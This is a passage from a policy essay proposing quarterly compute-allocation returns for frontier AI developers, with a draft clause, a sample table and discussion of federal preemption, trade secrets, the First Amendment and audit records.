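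The bill would require large developers to summarize internal-use risks every three months, much as state laws do. It would also let a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, set report formats. Very large developers would have to send this official a report after each independent assessment and include any additional information that regulations require. The official might use that provision to demand an allocation table without another act of Congress. It would be clearer to amend the bill to make developers report each kind of spending separately, along with their chip-hours.

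LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to evaluate models above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

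The companies' own proposals give Congress a reason to ask about AI labor. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal would treat AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks. OpenAI's proposal would have a federal center measure recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The center probably couldn't do that without knowing how much compute research agents use.

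Any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this requirement to favor light regulation. Reviving the 2023 reporting rule might not take a new bill, but the president would have to want the data.

### Would federal law block the states?

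In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so a federal statute is the larger threat to a state allocation rule.

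A discussion draft from June 2026 would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would block state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date. It would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

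A state's best reason to require an allocation return is to find out whether safety work is keeping up with catastrophic risk, but that purpose would bring the return under the federal ban. A state might avoid the ban by asking for compute data to plan its electricity supply, but it would then struggle to justify a row for safety research. If Congress passes the bill without an allocation item, the states will probably be unable to add one. Supporters of disclosure would therefore do better to get the item, or an exception for state reporting rules, into the federal text before the bill passes.

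### An outline clause

The following terms could go into any of these laws with small changes:

1. A developer must report if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
2. It counts every chip-hour that it and its affiliates used for AI, on owned or rented chips, and excludes chips it rented to others. This total is the denominator.
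3. It assigns each chip-hour to one of nine categories: serving customers, monitoring customers' use, training released models, private synthetic data, capabilities experiments, safety research and testing, safety fine-tuning, both, or unclear.
4. For each category, it states how many chip-hours its own AI models used to do research or engineering.
5. It files within 45 days of the end of each quarter. If it changes how it classifies work, it recalculates the previous four quarters.
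6. It labels each job when it approves the compute, converts different chips to H100-equivalents with a table the regulator publishes, and describes its method.
7. The total must be accurate to within 5% and each category to within 10%. If more than 2% of the total is unclear, the developer explains why.
8. The regulator receives the full return in confidence. Once a year, the developer publishes a shorter version that gives shares but not chip-hours.
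9. The chief executive and the most senior person responsible for safety sign every return.
10. A developer that knowingly or recklessly files a false figure pays a penalty for each day it leaves the figure uncorrected. One that promptly corrects an honest mistake pays nothing.

The first term uses the FRONTIER Act's spending test without its requirement of more than $50 million in revenue. That requirement would exclude a lab that sells nothing and uses its best models only for research, even though the lab might have more AI labor than many companies with products. Anthropic's proposal avoids this gap by covering developers above its compute threshold that have either high revenue or high R&D spending.

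The rules would have to set a much tighter error margin than the 30% the EU allows for training compute. Otherwise a developer could cut safety work from 105 million chip-hours to 74 million and call the difference measurement error. Chip-hours are easier to measure than FLOP, since the developer doesn't have to estimate utilization.

A daily penalty matters because a single fine of $1 million would be trivial for a company that spends $7 billion a year on compute. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a violation separately, so a false figure left in place for 90 days could cost $90 million. But its penalties for false statements by developers apply to specific filings, such as the transparency report, the registration statement and the report that very large developers send after an assessment. A separate allocation return would need its own ban on false statements, although a general federal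 law already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to the government about something material.

### A sample return

This is the sample developer's return for all four quarters combined. It uses the examples from the previous section, except that 67 million chip-hours of experiments have no usable label. The "both" row consists of 35 million chip-hours of evaluations that also guided capabilities research and 100 million that agents used on shared tools.

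| Category | Chip-hours (millions) | Used by AI research agents (millions) | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 1,682 | 0 | 48.0% |
| Monitoring customers' use | 70 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Training released models | 175 | 0 | Combined with the next two rows |
| Private synthetic data | 70 | 0 | Combined |
| Capabilities experiments | 1,200 | 37 | 41.2% for all three |
| Safety research and testing | 70 | 10 | 2.0% |
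| Safety fine-tuning | 35 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Both | 135 | 100 | 3.9% |
| Unclear | 67 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Total | 3,504 | 147 | 100%, of which agents used 4.2% |

Excluding the two customer rows, safety work accounts for 105 million of 1,752 million chip-hours, or 6%. If all the work marked "both" and "unclear" were safety work, the share would be 17.5%. A reader can see this range instead of relying on a single percentage chosen by the developer. Most of the range comes from the shared tools, so the regulator would know to ask about those first.

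The return also shows that agents did most of their work on tools that both kinds of research use. If the agents' total rose to 400 million chip-hours next year and their safety work stayed at 10 million, the regulator would see the change within 45 days of the quarter in which it began.

Current rules would have shown much less:

| Rule | What it would have shown | Matching part of the return |
|---|---|---|
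| EU notification | 4.1 × 10^26 operations, estimated before training | Training, safety fine-tuning and synthetic data, as one number |
| EU documentation form, on request | 3.0 × 10^26 operations, training time and energy | Training and safety fine-tuning, as one number |
| EU Model Report | A description of evaluators' resources, perhaps with a figure of 5 million chip-hours | A small part of safety testing |
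| California SB 53 | A framework and confidential risk summaries | No figures |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus the company's name on a list | No figures |
| 2023 US executive order | The clusters' maximum speed and the planned training run | A rough total, and the training run |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | That the developer spent at least $10 billion in three years, if it is in the top tier | No figures for compute |

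### Trade secrets and cost

Companies could fairly object to publishing the full table, because a rival could learn from it how a developer divides compute between experiments and synthetic data, or notice that a large training run has begun. Even Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluators, as the California Assembly committee quotes it, would prohibit the evaluators from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's cost or size.

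The public version deals with this by combining the three capabilities rows, leaving out the total and appearing only once a year. Rivals could still estimate a company's total from other sources and multiply it by the published shares, but they would get only a rough annual figure for capabilities as a whole, which is less useful than knowing which experiments worked. A company that could show a specific harm from publishing one row might ask the regulator to delay that row.

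US law restricts what governments can do with trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's data after promising confidentiality could be a taking of property that requires compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public. A confidential return avoids most of this risk if the regulator keeps its promise not to disclose it. Developers would find it harder to argue that the published shares are a trade secret like an ingredient list.

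The cost seems modest for companies this large. If the sample developer hired ten engineers at $1 million each to label jobs and prepare returns, it would spend $10 million a year, about 0.14% of its compute bill. The $1 billion spending test exempts nearly all university labs, for which that cost could be a burden.

### Can the government compel these figures?

A developer could argue that a US disclosure rule violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The 2025 executive order on state laws mentions this objection to rules that make AI developers report information.

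The most helpful precedent for regulators is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to include fee information in his advertisements. The decision lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The number of hours a chip ran is factual, but whether it was doing "safety" work is more open to dispute. The precedent also may not apply to compute returns, because they aren't advertisements.

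A developer could challenge a compulsory row labeled "safety" under the First Amendment, as X Corp. challenged a California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that those provisions were probably unconstitutional, partly because they made companies describe their policies in terms the state had chosen.

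The best defense is to define the rows by activity, such as "testing a model for dangerous capabilities", rather than with headings that invite the company to say how safe it is. The developer should also be able to attach an explanation. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), another appeals court rejected a requirement that companies state that their products had not been found free of minerals linked to armed groups in the Congo region. The court objected to the compelled label but left the other reporting duties in place. A rule on compute should likewise not make a developer call its safety share inadequate.

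I expect a duty to report to the regulator in confidence would survive a free-speech challenge. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's free-speech objection to giving regulators its holdings in confidence. I think a duty to publish has a reasonable but less certain chance. The law should therefore make the two duties severable, so that a court could strike down the duty to publish without ending the reports to the regulator.

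### Records to keep before anyone can check them

A false or careless figure could be worse than no figure, because it might reassure a regulator who would otherwise have asked questions. The shortage of competent auditors is also a problem. The California Chamber of Commerce and others called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly committee, though they wrote it to oppose an audit bill.

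A legislature could respond by requiring records first. For each job on its clusters, a developer would need to keep:

- the start and end times, and the number and type of chips
- the team, the purpose label, and who approved the label and when
- for inference, which model ran and whether it was serving a customer or an internal agent
- any later change to the label, with the reason

A developer would also need to keep a list of all the chips it owned or rented, with their idle hours, and the matching cloud invoices and electricity bills. Five years is a sensible period for keeping these records, since California already requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for that long.

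These records would let an auditor check the total without trusting the labels. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip and a data-center overhead of 1.2, the sample developer's 3.5 billion chip-hours would use about 5.5 million MWh of electricity. If the developer left out one of its four sites, the reported chip-hours would account for only 4.1 million MWh. An auditor comparing the return with the electricity bills would notice the gap, although a small omission could fall within the uncertainty about power use.

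The labels are easier to fake, so the developer should send the regulator a cryptographic hash of its job log every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one label in the file would produce a different code. The regulator can't learn anything about the jobs from the hashes, but an auditor who examines the log two years later can use them to check whether anyone has rewritten it. The auditor would still need to sample jobs and interview the people who ran them, because the hashes can't show whether a label was accurate when it was first recorded.

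Developers could start keeping these logs in the first year, file confidential returns in the second, and publish shares once an outside auditor has checked a full year. Until then, the regulator should treat every return as unaudited. The logs should come first because an auditor can examine old jobs later if they were logged, but without logs the developer can only guess what its chips were doing.
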